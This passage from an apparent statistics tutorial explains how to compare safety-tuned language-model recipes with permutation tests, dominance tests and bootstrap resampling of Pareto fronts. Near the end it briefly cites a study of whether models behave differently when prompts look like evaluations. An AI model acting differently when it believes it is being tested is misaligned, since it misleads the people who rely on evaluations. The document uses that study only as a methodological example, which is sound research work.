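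They also ran a second-order version of the test, which compares the second-order attainment functions. Its statistic is the largest gap, over all pairs of goals, between the shares of runs that attain both goals.

| Problem | Test | Largest gap | Critical value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, 21 runs each | first-order | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.091 |
| Controller, 21 runs each | second-order | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.016 |
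| Routes, 25 runs each | first-order | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.004 |
| Routes, 25 runs each | second-order | 0.840 | 0.720 | 0.002 |

A gap is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds the critical value. In the controller problem, the first-order gap was 12/21, equal to the critical value, so it was not significant. The smallest significant gap would have been 13/21. With a single score, 9/21 would have been enough, but the threshold is higher here because the test searches the whole plane.

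Both tests found a difference for the routes, and the algorithm with more possible changes did better wherever the gap exceeded the critical value. Only the second-order test found a difference for the controller. For the pairs of goals with significant gaps, the algorithm that spread its solutions was more likely to attain both goals. Fonseca and colleagues take this as support for the spreading technique.

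The disagreement shows that recipes can differ detectably in which goals they attain in the same run, even when the test on separate goals finds nothing significant. The first-order attainment functions may still differ. Suppose one recipe attains each of two goals in 90% of runs and another attains each in 60%, and that success at one goal is unrelated to success at the other. The gap is 30 points for each goal but 45 points for attaining both (81% against 36%). A second-order gap can therefore come from a first-order difference that the first test was too weak to detect. It can also occur when the first-order functions are equal, if the recipes differ in which goals they attain together, as the all-or-nothing and either-or recipes do.

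Fonseca and colleagues expect the second-order test to have more power because it uses more information. Searching over pairs of goals can't make D smaller, since pairing a goal with itself gives the first-order gap. But the critical value grows too, so the second-order test isn't necessarily more powerful in every case. An evaluator should choose one test in advance or correct for using both. With a Bonferroni correction, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.025, and the controller's second-order result still meets that threshold.

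### What the runs have to satisfy

The p-value is exact if the runs are *exchangeable* under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping runs between the groups does not change the probability of the data. Independent runs with the same distribution of fronts meet this condition. Runs are not exchangeable if the evaluator discards failed runs of only one recipe or scores an old baseline with a different version of the judge. The test may then detect the difference in how the runs were handled instead of a difference between the recipes.

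Equal attainment functions do not guarantee exchangeability, as the all-or-nothing and either-or recipes show. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) studies the same problem for means. If two groups have equal means but different variances and sizes, a permutation test of the difference can reject far too often, even in large samples. With equal group sizes, its error rate approaches the intended level as the samples grow. An EAF is an average of zeros and ones at each goal, so equal numbers of runs should offer similar protection here, which is a reason to be careful with the smaller design of three runs against four.

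### Runs that share a pretrained model

Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model are not independent draws from all the models a recipe could produce. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models that differed only in seed, then fine-tuned them on a new task about the positions of cities. Accuracy on combinations of cities absent from fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, most stayed close to their original accuracy.

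*The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports a similar pattern for a measure of gender bias in BERT, an early language model. The average over five fine-tuning runs varied by ±0.11 across pretraining seeds. It would have varied by only ±0.05 if the pretraining seed had made no difference.

Extra fine-tuning runs cannot make up for having too few bases. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) gives an extreme example. Each small base has a 10% chance of leading to answers that are always right, and otherwise leads to answers that are always wrong. Every larger base leads to right answers 20% of the time. With two bases of each size, there is a 1% chance that both small bases are the good kind, even with unlimited fine-tuning runs. The small model then appears 80 percentage points better, although it is 10 points worse on average.

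The remedy is to restrict the permutations. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, developed a general method for brain-imaging studies, where measurements of siblings or repeated measurements of one person are related. They allow only rearrangements that preserve these relationships. For fine-tuning runs, the right restriction depends on the design:

- If both recipes start from every base, the evaluator swaps labels only among runs from the same base. Each base is a *block*, and the number of allowed divisions is the product of the numbers for the separate blocks.
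- If each base belongs to only one recipe, the evaluator moves all the runs from a base together, because the base is the independent unit.

| Design | Allowed divisions | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bases for A and 2 others for B, with 5 runs per base | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 shared bases, with 2 runs of each recipe per base | 6³ = 216 | 0.009 |
| 5 shared bases, with 1 run of each recipe per base | 2⁵ = 32 | 0.063 |
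| 6 shared bases, with 1 run of each recipe per base | 2⁶ = 64 | 0.031 |

Only the second design can reach the 5% level, even though it has 12 runs and the first has 20. Ignoring the blocks in the first design would give 184,756 divisions, but the test could then produce a tiny p-value just because one base happened to perform well.

In the designs with shared bases, ignoring the blocks tends to hide real differences, because some divisions would put most runs from a good base in one group and create large gaps that the balanced experiment could not have produced.

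Permuting within blocks tests only whether the recipes differ when applied to these bases. Zitzler and colleagues describe the same limit for optimisation algorithms that begin from matched starting solutions, where the test compares how well the algorithms improve on those solutions. If all runs of both recipes start from a single base, there is only one block and every division of the runs is allowed, but the result applies only to that base.

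### Using the same prompts for every run

If every run of both recipes answers the same prompts, the test is still exact. Once the prompts are fixed, runs of identical recipes have the same distribution of fronts. But the result is then conditional on those prompts. (Generalising to new ones requires resampling the prompts as well.)

Suppose two recipes are equally safe on average across all jailbreaks, but one resists role-play better and the other resists requests in code better. If role-play happens to be overrepresented in the 100 prompts used, the recipes' attainment functions for those prompts differ. More runs make the statistical test more likely to detect this difference, but they can't show that it would disappear with other prompts.

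Giving A one set of prompts and B another is worse, because the runs are then not exchangeable.

### Low power at the ends of the curve

The test is weakest at goals that almost no runs or almost all runs attain. Goals that almost no runs attain are common at the ends of the curve, for example 99% safety with modest helpfulness.

Moscovich Eiger, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *The Calibrated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, explain the same weakness in the test for a single score. Chance variation is largest in the middle of a distribution, so the largest gap tends to occur there and can hide a smaller but more significant gap in the tails. D has the same critical value at every goal, even though, with 21 runs of each recipe, the gap between two EAFs has a standard error of 15 points at a goal that both recipes attain half the time and only 7 points at one that both attain 5% of the time.

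Suppose 6 of A's 21 runs attain a demanding safety goal and none of B's do. If the evaluator had chosen this goal in advance, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, would give a p-value of 0.02. But the gap between the two proportions is only 0.29, half the first-order critical value in the controller experiment.

For comparing a sample with a known distribution, Moscovich Eiger and colleagues solve the problem by looking for the most significant deviation instead of the largest. An evaluator could adapt the idea by calculating Fisher's p-value at every goal and using the smallest as the test statistic. The permutation procedure works in the same way, as long as the evaluator finds the smallest p-value again for every division. This makes the test more sensitive at the ends and somewhat less sensitive in the middle.

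A developer who only cares about part of the curve can instead restrict the search to that part before seeing the data. Searching fewer goals leaves fewer opportunities for a large difference to arise by chance, so the critical value falls or stays the same.

### Testing only at the largest gap

A test at the goal with the largest gap is invalid if it treats that goal as the only one considered. The evaluator picked the goal for its large gap, and noise produces a largest gap somewhere even when the recipes are identical.

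In the controller experiment, the largest gap was 12 runs out of 21. Fisher's test at that goal alone would give a p-value of at most about 0.0005, whatever the exact counts. The permutation test gave 0.091 because it repeated the search for the largest gap in every division.

Testing many goals separately causes the same problem. In 1996, Fonseca and Fleming compared a similar pair of genetic algorithms, also with 21 runs each, by testing points all along the median front of the pooled runs. At the 95% confidence level, the algorithm that spread its solutions seemed better at the ends and worse in the middle. At 99%, its disadvantage in the middle was no longer significant. They warned that they had run many tests and that the results at neighbouring points were probably related.

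One valid way to find where two recipes differ is to choose a goal using some of the runs and test for a difference at that goal on the rest, which requires enough runs for both steps. Another, which Zitzler and colleagues recommend for plots, is to compare the gap at every goal with the critical value for the largest gap. If the recipes have the same distribution of fronts, this method has at most a 5% chance of marking any goal as significant.

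## From a difference to a claim of superiority

A significant two-sided permutation test shows that two recipes differ, but not that either is better. The attainment functions need to differ at only one goal, and either recipe may lead there. As Zitzler and colleagues note in their 2008 review, the test cannot determine whether one EAF lies above the other everywhere. With enough runs, it would detect a difference between the steady and erratic recipes described earlier, although the steady one is more likely to attain (70, 70) and the erratic one is more likely to attain (80, 80). Marking the goals with significant gaps doesn't establish superiority either, because a recipe that trails at every marked goal may lead slightly at the unmarked ones.

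### Three meanings of "A beats B"

A claim that recipe A beats recipe B can mean at least three things:

- *Attainment superiority*: A is at least as likely as B to attain every goal, and more likely to attain at least one.
- *Pairwise superiority*: if we draw one run of each recipe at random, A's front is better than B's more often than the reverse.
- *Mean superiority*: A has the higher mean of some chosen indicator, such as hypervolume.

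Pairwise superiority, mean hypervolume and attainment superiority can lead to different conclusions. Suppose A always gives the single point (70, 70), while B gives (69, 69) in 60% of runs and (90, 90) in the other 40%. A has pairwise superiority because its front is better in 60% of pairs. B has the higher mean hypervolume, 857 compared with 400 for A, measured from (50, 50). Neither has attainment superiority, because A is more likely to attain (70, 70) and B is more likely to attain (80, 80).

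Attainment superiority guarantees a mean hypervolume at least as high from any reference point, because mean hypervolume is the attainment function added up over goals. It does not guarantee pairwise superiority, as these two recipes show:

| Recipe | Share of runs | Front |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | {(90, 60), (75, 75), (60, 90)} |
| A | 60% | {(75, 60), (60, 75)} |
| B | one third | {(90, 60), (60, 75)} |
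| B | one third | {(75, 75)} |
| B | one third | {(75, 60), (60, 90)} |

Every run of either recipe attains the goals up to (75, 60) and (60, 75). A attains each of the more demanding goals up to (90, 60), (75, 75) or (60, 90) in 40% of runs, and B in 33%. A therefore has attainment superiority, and its mean hypervolume from (50, 50) is 610, compared with 575 for B. Yet B's front is better in 60% of pairs, because A's successes all fall in the same 40% of runs, and every run of B beats all of A's other runs.

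A developer with one goal and the budget for one training run needs to know which recipe is more likely to attain that goal. Someone who can train several models and keep the best needs to compare the best results each recipe is likely to produce. In the example with single points, three runs of B have a 78% chance of including at least one (90, 90), so B would be the natural choice. Zitzler and colleagues describe permutation tests for such best-case or worst-case claims, but their example uses 30 batches of ten runs for each algorithm, which few people could afford for language models.

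### Choosing the null hypothesis

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether one country has less poverty than another wherever the poverty line is drawn. One income distribution *stochastically dominates* another at first order if, for every income level, the share of people below that level is no larger in the first distribution than in the second. Attainment superiority is the same idea with runs in place of people and goals in place of income levels.

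Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, contrast two null hypotheses. Most earlier tests took dominance as the null. Rejecting it shows that A does not dominate B, but failing to reject it shows only that the data do not contradict dominance, perhaps because there are too few. For example, with two runs of each recipe, there are six ways to divide the four runs between the recipes, so the p-value of a one-sided permutation test is at least 1/6. The test would reject neither "A dominates B" nor "B dominates A".

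The other choice is to take "A does not dominate B" as the null, so that rejecting it means concluding that A dominates B. This requires convincing evidence that A leads at every goal, because the null is true if B does at least as well at even one.

An *intersection-union test* of whether A dominates B tests A's lead at each goal separately, and supports dominance only if every result is significant at the 5% level. The overall p-value is the largest of the separate p-values. Unlike a search for the largest gap, this procedure needs no correction for the number of goals, because if A does not dominate B, there is some goal at which A has no lead. A false claim of dominance would require a significant result at that particular goal, which has at most a 5% chance.

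Suppose a developer names three goals in advance and runs each recipe ten times:

| Goal | A's runs that attain it | B's runs that attain it | One-sided Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 85) | 10 | 5 | 0.016 |
| (80, 75) | 9 | 4 | 0.029 |
| (90, 60) | 8 | 4 | 0.085 |

The overall p-value is 0.085, so the developer cannot claim superiority at all three goals, even though A leads by at least four runs at each. If B had attained (90, 60) in one fewer run, the p-value there would have been 0.035 and the developer could have made the claim. Requiring a significant result at every goal reduces power. If each separate test has an 80% chance of detecting A's lead, the chance that all three do so is between 40% and 80%, depending on how closely their results are related.

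### Why dominance everywhere is impossible to establish

Every run attains a goal of 0% safety and 0% helpfulness, and no run attains a goal above 100%. Both attainment functions are equal there, so A cannot have a lead. Near these extremes A may have a lead, but the data contain almost no information about it. Take a goal that all n runs of A attain and all but one run of B attain. The gap is 1/n, and dividing it by its estimated standard error gives

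t = √(n / (n − 1))

This statistic is close to 1 however many runs there are, but a one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 1.64. Davidson and Duclos use this calculation to show that nobody can establish dominance over the full range of two continuous distributions.

Their remedy is *restricted* dominance, which covers only a range chosen in advance. For incomes, they argue that exact amounts need not matter below some level, because everyone there is in extreme deprivation. A developer could restrict the claim to goals with safety between 80% and 95% and helpfulness between 60% and 85%, if no deployment would operate outside those limits.

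Even large samples may support a claim of superiority over only a limited range. Davidson and Duclos compared the incomes of about 49,600 American and 25,000 British households, adjusted for household size. At the 5% level, they could conclude that Britain had less poverty than the United States for every poverty line between $1,550 and $5,680 a year, in 2000 dollars. They found this range from the data and liken its ends to the limits of a confidence interval. An evaluator can do the same with goals by fixing a series of regions before the test, each containing the previous one, and reporting the largest in which every goal passes.

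One test can cover all of the infinitely many goals in a rectangle, because the chance of attaining a goal never rises as the goal gets stricter. It is enough to compare A at the strictest corner with B at the easiest. If A attains (90, 80) in nine of ten runs and B attains (85, 75) in four of ten, the one-sided p-value is 0.029, and we can conclude that A is more likely than B to attain each goal in the rectangle.

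The evaluator can also deal with the extremes by allowing a margin, and try to show that A is never more than, say, 10 percentage points less likely than B to attain a goal. At a goal that every run of both recipes attains, the p-value is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 with 29 runs of each recipe. Ruling out a 10-point deficit takes many more runs in the middle of the range, about 135 of each recipe if both attain the goal exactly half the time in the data. A claim of superiority also requires showing that A is more likely than B to attain some goal, which the evaluator can test at one goal named in advance.

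Small samples are a problem for restricted dominance too. In their simulations with a single score, Davidson and Duclos tested pairs of distributions that touched at one point, so that dominance just failed. A test based on the smallest t value should have given a false positive 5% of the time, but with samples of 32 and 19 it did so only 0.4% of the time. When dominance was real, this test rarely detected it with samples of up to about 500, while a bootstrap version had useful power from about 64. Few training experiments have even 64 runs, so for most recipes a short list of goals is more realistic than a region.

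### Dominance ranking

*Dominance ranking* tests for pairwise superiority without scoring the fronts. Zitzler and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Give each run of A a rank equal to the number of B's runs whose fronts are better than its own, and rank B's runs against A's in the same way. Low ranks are good.
2. Add up the ranks for each recipe and take the difference.
3. Run a permutation test on this difference, ranking the runs again for every division.

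The usual tables for rank tests do not apply, because they assume that any two results can be ordered, and fronts can be incomparable.

The sum of A's ranks is the number of pairs in which B's front is better, and the sum of B's ranks is the number in which A's is better. With r runs of A and s runs of B, the difference divided by rs therefore estimates

P(A's front is better) − P(B's front is better)

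In the previous section's example with three runs of each recipe, A's front is better in eight of the nine pairs. The other pair, (80, 70) and (65, 75), is incomparable. A's ranks are 0, 0 and 0, and B's are 3, 2 and 3, so the difference is 8. Of the 20 possible divisions, only the actual one and the one with A and B swapped give a difference this large, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10. The test based on the largest gap between the EAFs gave 0.20 for the same runs. If the evaluator had predicted in advance that A would win, the one-sided p-value would be 0.05.

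Zitzler and colleagues recommend starting any comparison with dominance ranking, because the result does not depend on anyone's preferences between safety and helpfulness. The permutation test assumes that the two recipes produce fronts with the same distribution, so a significant result rejects that assumption but does not prove pairwise superiority. Zitzler and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they say a significant result is enough to conclude which algorithm generates the better fronts.

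Neither the all-or-nothing recipe nor the either-or recipe from the discussion of attainment functions has pairwise superiority, because half of the all-or-nothing runs give a front better than any either-or front and the other half give a worse one. With ten runs of each, the test at the 5% level still gives a significant result 10.9% of the time. This happens whenever at least eight of the all-or-nothing runs turn out well or at least eight turn out badly. The test is right to reject in these cases because the recipes do differ, but it would be wrong to claim that one of them usually wins. To check such a claim, an evaluator can bootstrap the runs of each recipe separately and report an interval for the difference between the two probabilities.

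Dominance ranking also ignores incomparable pairs. If every front of A crosses every front of B, all the ranks are zero and the test detects no difference. A could also have pairwise superiority by being better in 3% of pairs and worse in 1%, with the other 96% incomparable. Reporting all three shares shows when most pairs are incomparable.

### Rank tests on an indicator

An indicator turns each run into a number, so it can order fronts even when they cross. Researchers usually compare two sets of these numbers with the *Mann-Whitney test*, which pools and ranks them. Zitzler and colleagues recommend the *Kruskal-Wallis test* for more than two algorithms, and the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* if the runs come in matched pairs, as when both recipes start from the same pretrained models.

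In the example with three runs each, A's hypervolumes, measured from (50, 50), are 750, 600 and 775, and B's are 240, 375 and 285. Every A value is higher than every B value, so the two-sided p-value is again 0.10. The incomparable pair, A's (80, 70) and B's (65, 75), now counts as a win for A, by 600 to 375, but only because the points are ranked by hypervolume. A user who needs 75% helpfulness would choose B's point.

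A significant Mann-Whitney result for hypervolume supports the claim that a random run of A is more likely than not to have a higher hypervolume than a random run of B. This claim is weaker than pairwise superiority, because A could have the higher hypervolume in every comparison without ever producing a better front.

The result does not show that A has a higher mean either. In the earlier example where A always gives (70, 70), A has the higher hypervolume in 60% of pairs, but B's mean hypervolume is more than twice as high. With enough runs, a Mann-Whitney test would significantly favour A and a test of the means would significantly favour B. The evaluator therefore has to choose both the indicator and the test before seeing the results.

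Using two indicators doesn't remove the choice, because they can disagree about which algorithm is best. Wang, Hernández Castellanos and Eftimov (2020), in *On Statistical Analysis of MOEAs with Multiple Performance Indicators*, ran four search algorithms 20 times each on 16 problems with different numbers of objectives. They scored the results with hypervolume and with a measure of distance from a well-spread set of ideal points. With 15 objectives, for instance, NSGA-III was better than SPEA-SDE on hypervolume but worse on the distance measure.

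Wang and colleagues propose testing both scores together, which can reveal a difference even when the algorithms overlap on each score separately. If the joint test is significant, they find the weighted sum of the scores that best separates the algorithms and rank them by its mean. The joint test is useful, but the ranking is hard to interpret. The weights come from the data and reflect where the algorithms differ most, which may not be what any user cares about. They also varied widely between problems.

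### Several benchmarks and several criteria

A safety comparison may cover many benchmarks and include criteria such as cost. A common shortcut is to rank the methods on each benchmark and average the ranks. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, give an example of how this can fail:

| Method | Benchmarks 1 to 3 | Benchmarks 4 and 5 |
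|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With only the first two methods, the first has the better average rank because it wins on three of the five benchmarks. Adding the third method moves the first method from rank 1 to rank 2 on benchmarks 1 to 3, and from rank 2 to rank 3 on benchmarks 4 and 5. The second method now has the better average rank of the two, although neither method's scores have changed.

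*Generalized stochastic dominance* avoids this by comparing only the two methods in question. Each benchmark gives each method a list of scores, such as (safety, helpfulness). A *utility function* assigns a value to every possible list, and it has to follow two rules:

- An improvement on some criteria with no loss on the others raises the value.
- Of two improvements, the one that is at least as large on every measured scale adds at least as much value.

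Method A dominates method B if A's average utility over benchmarks is at least as high as B's for every utility function that follows the rules, so the comparison doesn't require choosing a particular one.

Without the rule about sizes, this is ordinary stochastic dominance, which is stricter than comparing the chances of attaining each goal. Suppose A scores (80, 80) on half the benchmarks and (60, 60) on the rest, while B scores (80, 60) on half and (60, 80) on the rest. A is at least as likely as B to attain each goal that sets a minimum on both axes. But a user who is satisfied with 80% on either axis gets it from B every time and from A only half the time, so A does not dominate B.

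The rule about sizes makes more methods comparable because it leaves fewer functions to satisfy, but it is a strong assumption. If both axes are measured scales and every combination of scores is possible, only weighted sums follow both rules, and A dominates B exactly when A's mean is at least as high as B's on both axes. A and B in the example would then be equally good. The rule also implies that raising safety from 50% to 59% is as valuable as raising it from 90% to 99%, which many developers would reject.

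To check dominance in a sample, Jansen and colleagues use linear programming to find the allowed utility function that is least favourable to A. If A's average is still at least as high as B's, A dominates in the sample. They then run a permutation test, reassigning the lists of scores to the two methods. They wanted to use "A does not dominate B" as the null hypothesis, but found the statistic's distribution too difficult to analyse. Instead, they test the null that B dominates A, using permutations for the borderline case in which both methods have the same distribution of scores. A significant result is therefore evidence of a systematic difference in A's favour but, unlike a significant result from Davidson and Duclos's test, does not establish dominance.

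The test requires scores on a common scale and treats the benchmarks as a random sample of all relevant ones. A handful of well-known safety benchmarks is hardly a random sample. The test also takes one list of scores per benchmark rather than a whole front, so the evaluator has to fix each method's setting beforehand or summarise its front with indicators.

### Scoring fronts by known preferences

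If the users' preferences are known, requiring superiority at every goal wastes data on goals that nobody has. In *On Set-Based Multiobjective Optimization*, Zitzler, Thiele and Bader first define formally what kind of front people want, then compare algorithms by that definition. For a developer with one fixed goal, each run is a success or a failure. If one recipe succeeds in all ten of its runs and the other in six of ten, the one-sided p-value is 0.043, even if the fronts cross elsewhere.

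Other users are willing to trade one axis against the other. If a user gives safety the weight w and helpfulness the weight 1 − w, a front is worth as much as its best setting:

value = max over points of [w × safety + (1 − w) × helpfulness]

For the two incomparable fronts used throughout,

A = {(90, 60), (80, 75), (70, 85)}

B = {(88, 58), (78, 74), (60, 90)}

the values are as follows:

| Weight on safety | Value of A | Value of B |
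|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| 1/2 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| 1/4 | 81.25 | 82.5 |

A is better when safety has a weight above one third, and B is better when the weight is below that. Averaged over these three weights, as in the R2 score, A scores 0.75 points higher, but a user who gives safety a weight of one quarter should still choose B. An average over weights therefore makes sense when the weights reflect the mix of users, but it can mislead an individual user.

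A weighted sum also describes some preferences badly. On the front {(90, 50), (68, 68), (50, 90)}, the middle point never has the highest sum, whatever the weights. Yet it is the only acceptable setting for a developer who needs at least 65% on both axes. Zitzler and colleagues suggest the *Tchebycheff function* for such cases, which scores a point by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With (100, 100) as the ideal and equal weights, the middle point is best because its largest shortfall is 32 points, compared with 50 for each of the others.

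Developers often know their preferences only partly. A developer may be sure that safety matters at least as much as helpfulness but not know how much more. The evaluator can then compare the mean values of A and B at a grid of safety weights from 1/2 to 1, and claim superiority at every weight in the grid if every test is significant. This is another intersection-union test, so it needs no correction for the number of weights, as long as the developer fixed the range before seeing the fronts.

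## Comparing two finished models when there are no seeds to vary

The permutation tests above need several training runs of each recipe, but often there is only one finished model from each. The evaluator can then vary only the prompts, the sampled answers and the judge's labels, so the result applies to the two models and not to their recipes.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap treats the prompts in hand as a stand-in for all prompts of the same kind. It draws new test sets of the same size from them with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The variation between these *replicates* estimates how much the results would change with new prompts. For two fronts, the procedure is:

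1. Run both models at every setting on the same prompts. Store the results in one table for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, with a row for each prompt and a column for each model and setting.
2. Redraw the rows of each table separately, keeping the original number of rows. Each row brings along the results of both models at all settings.
3. Recalculate every score, with redrawn calibration labels if the scores include a correction for the judge's errors. Then rebuild both fronts.
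4. Record whether A is better, B is better, the fronts are the same or they are incomparable. Also record epsilon in both directions and the goals that each front attains.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, typically 10,000.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, resampled this way. They sent 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests to open models that accept images, once as text alone and once with a blank white image attached. Each replicate redrew the harmful and harmless requests separately and kept the two answers to each request together. The blank image clearly changed how readily the models refused overall in 17 of 22 configurations, making ten stricter and seven looser.

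Keeping the rows intact preserves the advantage of testing both models on the same prompts. Wang gives an example with two training runs tested on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. Redrawing the problems separately for each run hid the difference between the runs. Using the same redrawn problems for both runs gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each problem's results over five consecutive saved versions raised this to 3.5.

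A row with one answer per prompt already contains answer noise, so the evaluator doesn't need to add more. If a row has several answers, the evaluator averages them before redrawing.

Requiring A to be better in 95% of replicates is stricter than requiring each of its leads to be significant at the 5% level. Suppose each model has one setting, and A leads by 1.645 standard errors on each axis. Each lead is just significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so an intersection-union test supports A. But if the errors on the two axes are independent, A is better on both in only 0.95² ≈ 90% of replicates. With three pairs of settings and six independent leads of this size, the share falls to about 74%. This share is also not the probability that A really is better.

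### Attainment functions without training runs

An evaluator can also calculate the share of replicates that attain each goal and plot it like an EAF. Suppose a model has one setting, which scores (80, 75) on 200 prompts of each kind. About 64% of replicates will attain the goal (78, 72). This share indicates how strongly the test results support the claim that this particular model attains the goal, not how often training runs would produce a model that does.

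More data affects the two kinds of attainment function differently. If the model has the same scores on 2,000 prompts of each kind, about 99% of replicates attain the goal. With unlimited prompts, the share approaches 0% or 100% unless the model lies exactly on the goal's boundary. But a recipe's attainment function can stay at 64% no matter how many prompts and runs the evaluator uses, because some runs produce better models than others.

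A permutation test therefore can't use replicates in place of runs. Ten thousand replicates of each model would give a tiny p-value for almost any measured difference, and the evaluator could shrink it further just by generating more.

### Nested resampling when there are several runs

With several runs of each recipe, the bootstrap can resample both runs and prompts, as the *Multi-Bootstrap* in *The MultiBERTs* does. Each replicate draws training seeds and test examples separately, both with replacement, and averages the results of the chosen seeds on the chosen examples. If both recipes start from the same pretrained models, each replicate uses the same draw of pretrained models for both. Otherwise it draws seeds separately for each recipe but still uses the same examples for both. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuning runs, the method averages their results and resamples only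 the pretrained models.

A result can look too certain if the analysis leaves out noise from either the seeds or the test items. *The MultiBERTs* compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using 25 pretrained models for each and a test with 60 occupations. The p-value was 0.005 with only the seeds resampled, 0.053 with only the occupations resampled, and 0.132 with both resampled.

*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models trained on long sequences of observations, reports a similar reversal. The interval for one small improvement ran from 0.0004 to 0.0075 when results were averaged over five seeds. When the bootstrap also resampled the seeds, the interval ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, and the study reported no effect.

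If all runs answered the same prompts, each replicate should also use one draw of prompts for all of them. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), which compares training methods that reduce over-refusal, instead describes redrawing seeds first and then prompts within each selected seed. An unusually hard set of prompts affects every run, but drawing different prompts for each seed treats that effect as independent across seeds, so it would tend to average out.

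In the earlier variance example with ten runs, 100 shared prompts and one answer per prompt, the true standard error of a recipe's safety was 2.3 points. Separate draws of prompts would put it at about 1.9 points, and a shared draw at about 2.7. The shared-draw estimate is too high because redrawing both runs and prompts counts the answer noise more than once. Comparing two methods on the same prompts cancels much of the shared luck, but not the part that comes from prompts on which one method is consistently better.

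Resampling can't make up for a lack of runs, either. Resampling three runs underestimates the variance between runs by a third on average, so it helps that *SafeEvo* (2026) reports each run individually as well as a bootstrap over 159 harmful prompts. It compares safety training restricted to a selected part of a model with training restricted to random parts of the same size. For Llama, the highest attack success rate among four runs with the selected part was 8.81%, and the lowest among 18 runs with random parts was 11.32%. Only one of the 7,315 ways to divide the 22 runs into groups of four and 18 puts the four lowest rates in the smaller group.

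### Prompts that come in groups

Many benchmarks rewrite the same request several times or put many requests into the same jailbreak template. A model that resists one version will often resist the others, so the prompts are not independent. The bootstrap then has to resample whole groups of prompts that share a request or template. A group drawn twice in the same replicate counts as two groups.

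Grouped prompts can give much less information than the same number of independent ones. If each group has m prompts and the correlation between results in the same group is ρ, the variance of the mean is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, has a public test set with four variants of each of 44 behaviours. With ρ = 0.5, its 176 tasks would give about as much information as 70 independent ones.

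When every request appears in every template, each replicate should redraw the requests and the templates separately and use all combinations of the two. When a benchmark pairs a harmful and a harmless prompt on each topic, each replicate should redraw topics and keep both prompts for every topic drawn. This is an exception to the rule of redrawing harmful and harmless prompts separately.

P-values can also be unreliable when there are few groups. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like part of an evaluation. One analysis used 20 items with 84 answers each and a bootstrap that resampled whole items. For refusals, the p-value was 0.050 with the standard formula and 0.062 with the bootstrap. For harmful answers, it rose from 0.025 to 0.18, although the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of replicates.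 In some replicates, almost none or almost all of the answers were harmful, which made the estimated standard errors unstable. The study kept 0.025 as its main result, but neither figure is reliable with only 20 items, and collecting more answers to the same items would help little.

The bootstrap fails if a model gives no harmful answers. Every replicate then shows 100% safety, so the interval has no width. An exact binomial bound is appropriate here. With 100 independent prompts, the true harmful compliance rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level.

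### Near-ties for a place on the front

A front depends on which settings score highest, and the bootstrap works poorly when two settings are nearly equal. In the earlier example of two settings with a true safety of 80%, each tested on its own 200 prompts, the higher measured score was 1.6 points too high on average. Estimating this excess by how much further the higher score rises in the replicates gives only 0.7 points on average. With four times as many prompts, the estimate is still less than half the true excess, at 0.3 points compared with 0.8.

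Fang and Santos (2014) show in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* that, when the errors in the original estimates are approximately normal, the standard bootstrap gives the right distribution for a function of those estimates only if the function is differentiable at the true values. The maximum of two numbers has a kink where they are equal, so it is not differentiable there. *Valuing Winners* (2026) similarly finds that, in experiments that select the best of several treatments, the bootstrap fails if the treatments are equally good and works if their means are well apart. Hypervolume and epsilon both involve maxima, so they have kinks where settings tie.

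Membership of the front is even less stable, because a setting is either on it or not. Suppose two settings have the same true safety and the second is clearly less helpful. The second is on the measured front only if its measured safety happens to be higher. The share of replicates that place it on the front is then about equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so there is about a one in ten chance that the share is at least 90%. Using more prompts doesn't change this.

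Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, measured the stability of real fronts in a study of methods that shorten the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They compared the original Qwen3-8B with five versions with shortened reasoning, using trustworthiness and average length in tokens (pieces of words). They drew 10,000 paired replicates for each benchmark and counted how often the front had exactly the same members as in the full data.

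| Benchmark | What it measures | Exact front recovered |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusal of harmful requests | 30.8% |
| AgentHarm | completion of harmful tasks | 67.8% |
| MMLU-ProX | accuracy in many languages | 76.6% |
| FaithEval | admitting that a question has no answer in the text | 95.3% |

Zeng and colleagues explain that the figure for HarmBench is low because other versions close to the front sometimes joined it. The original members usually stayed on the front, the unshortened model in 91.2% of replicates and a version called TokenSkip in 99.8%.

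TokenSkip refused 65.3% of the 400 requests, one more request than a version trained with preference data, which refused 65.0%. TokenSkip averaged 500 tokens, and another version, L1-Max, averaged 505. If each of these near-ties had an even chance of reversing, independently of the other, the front would stay exactly the same in about a quarter of replicates. The gaps were larger on FaithEval, where the two versions on the front averaged over 50 fewer tokens than any other, and no other version scored within three points of the better of the two.

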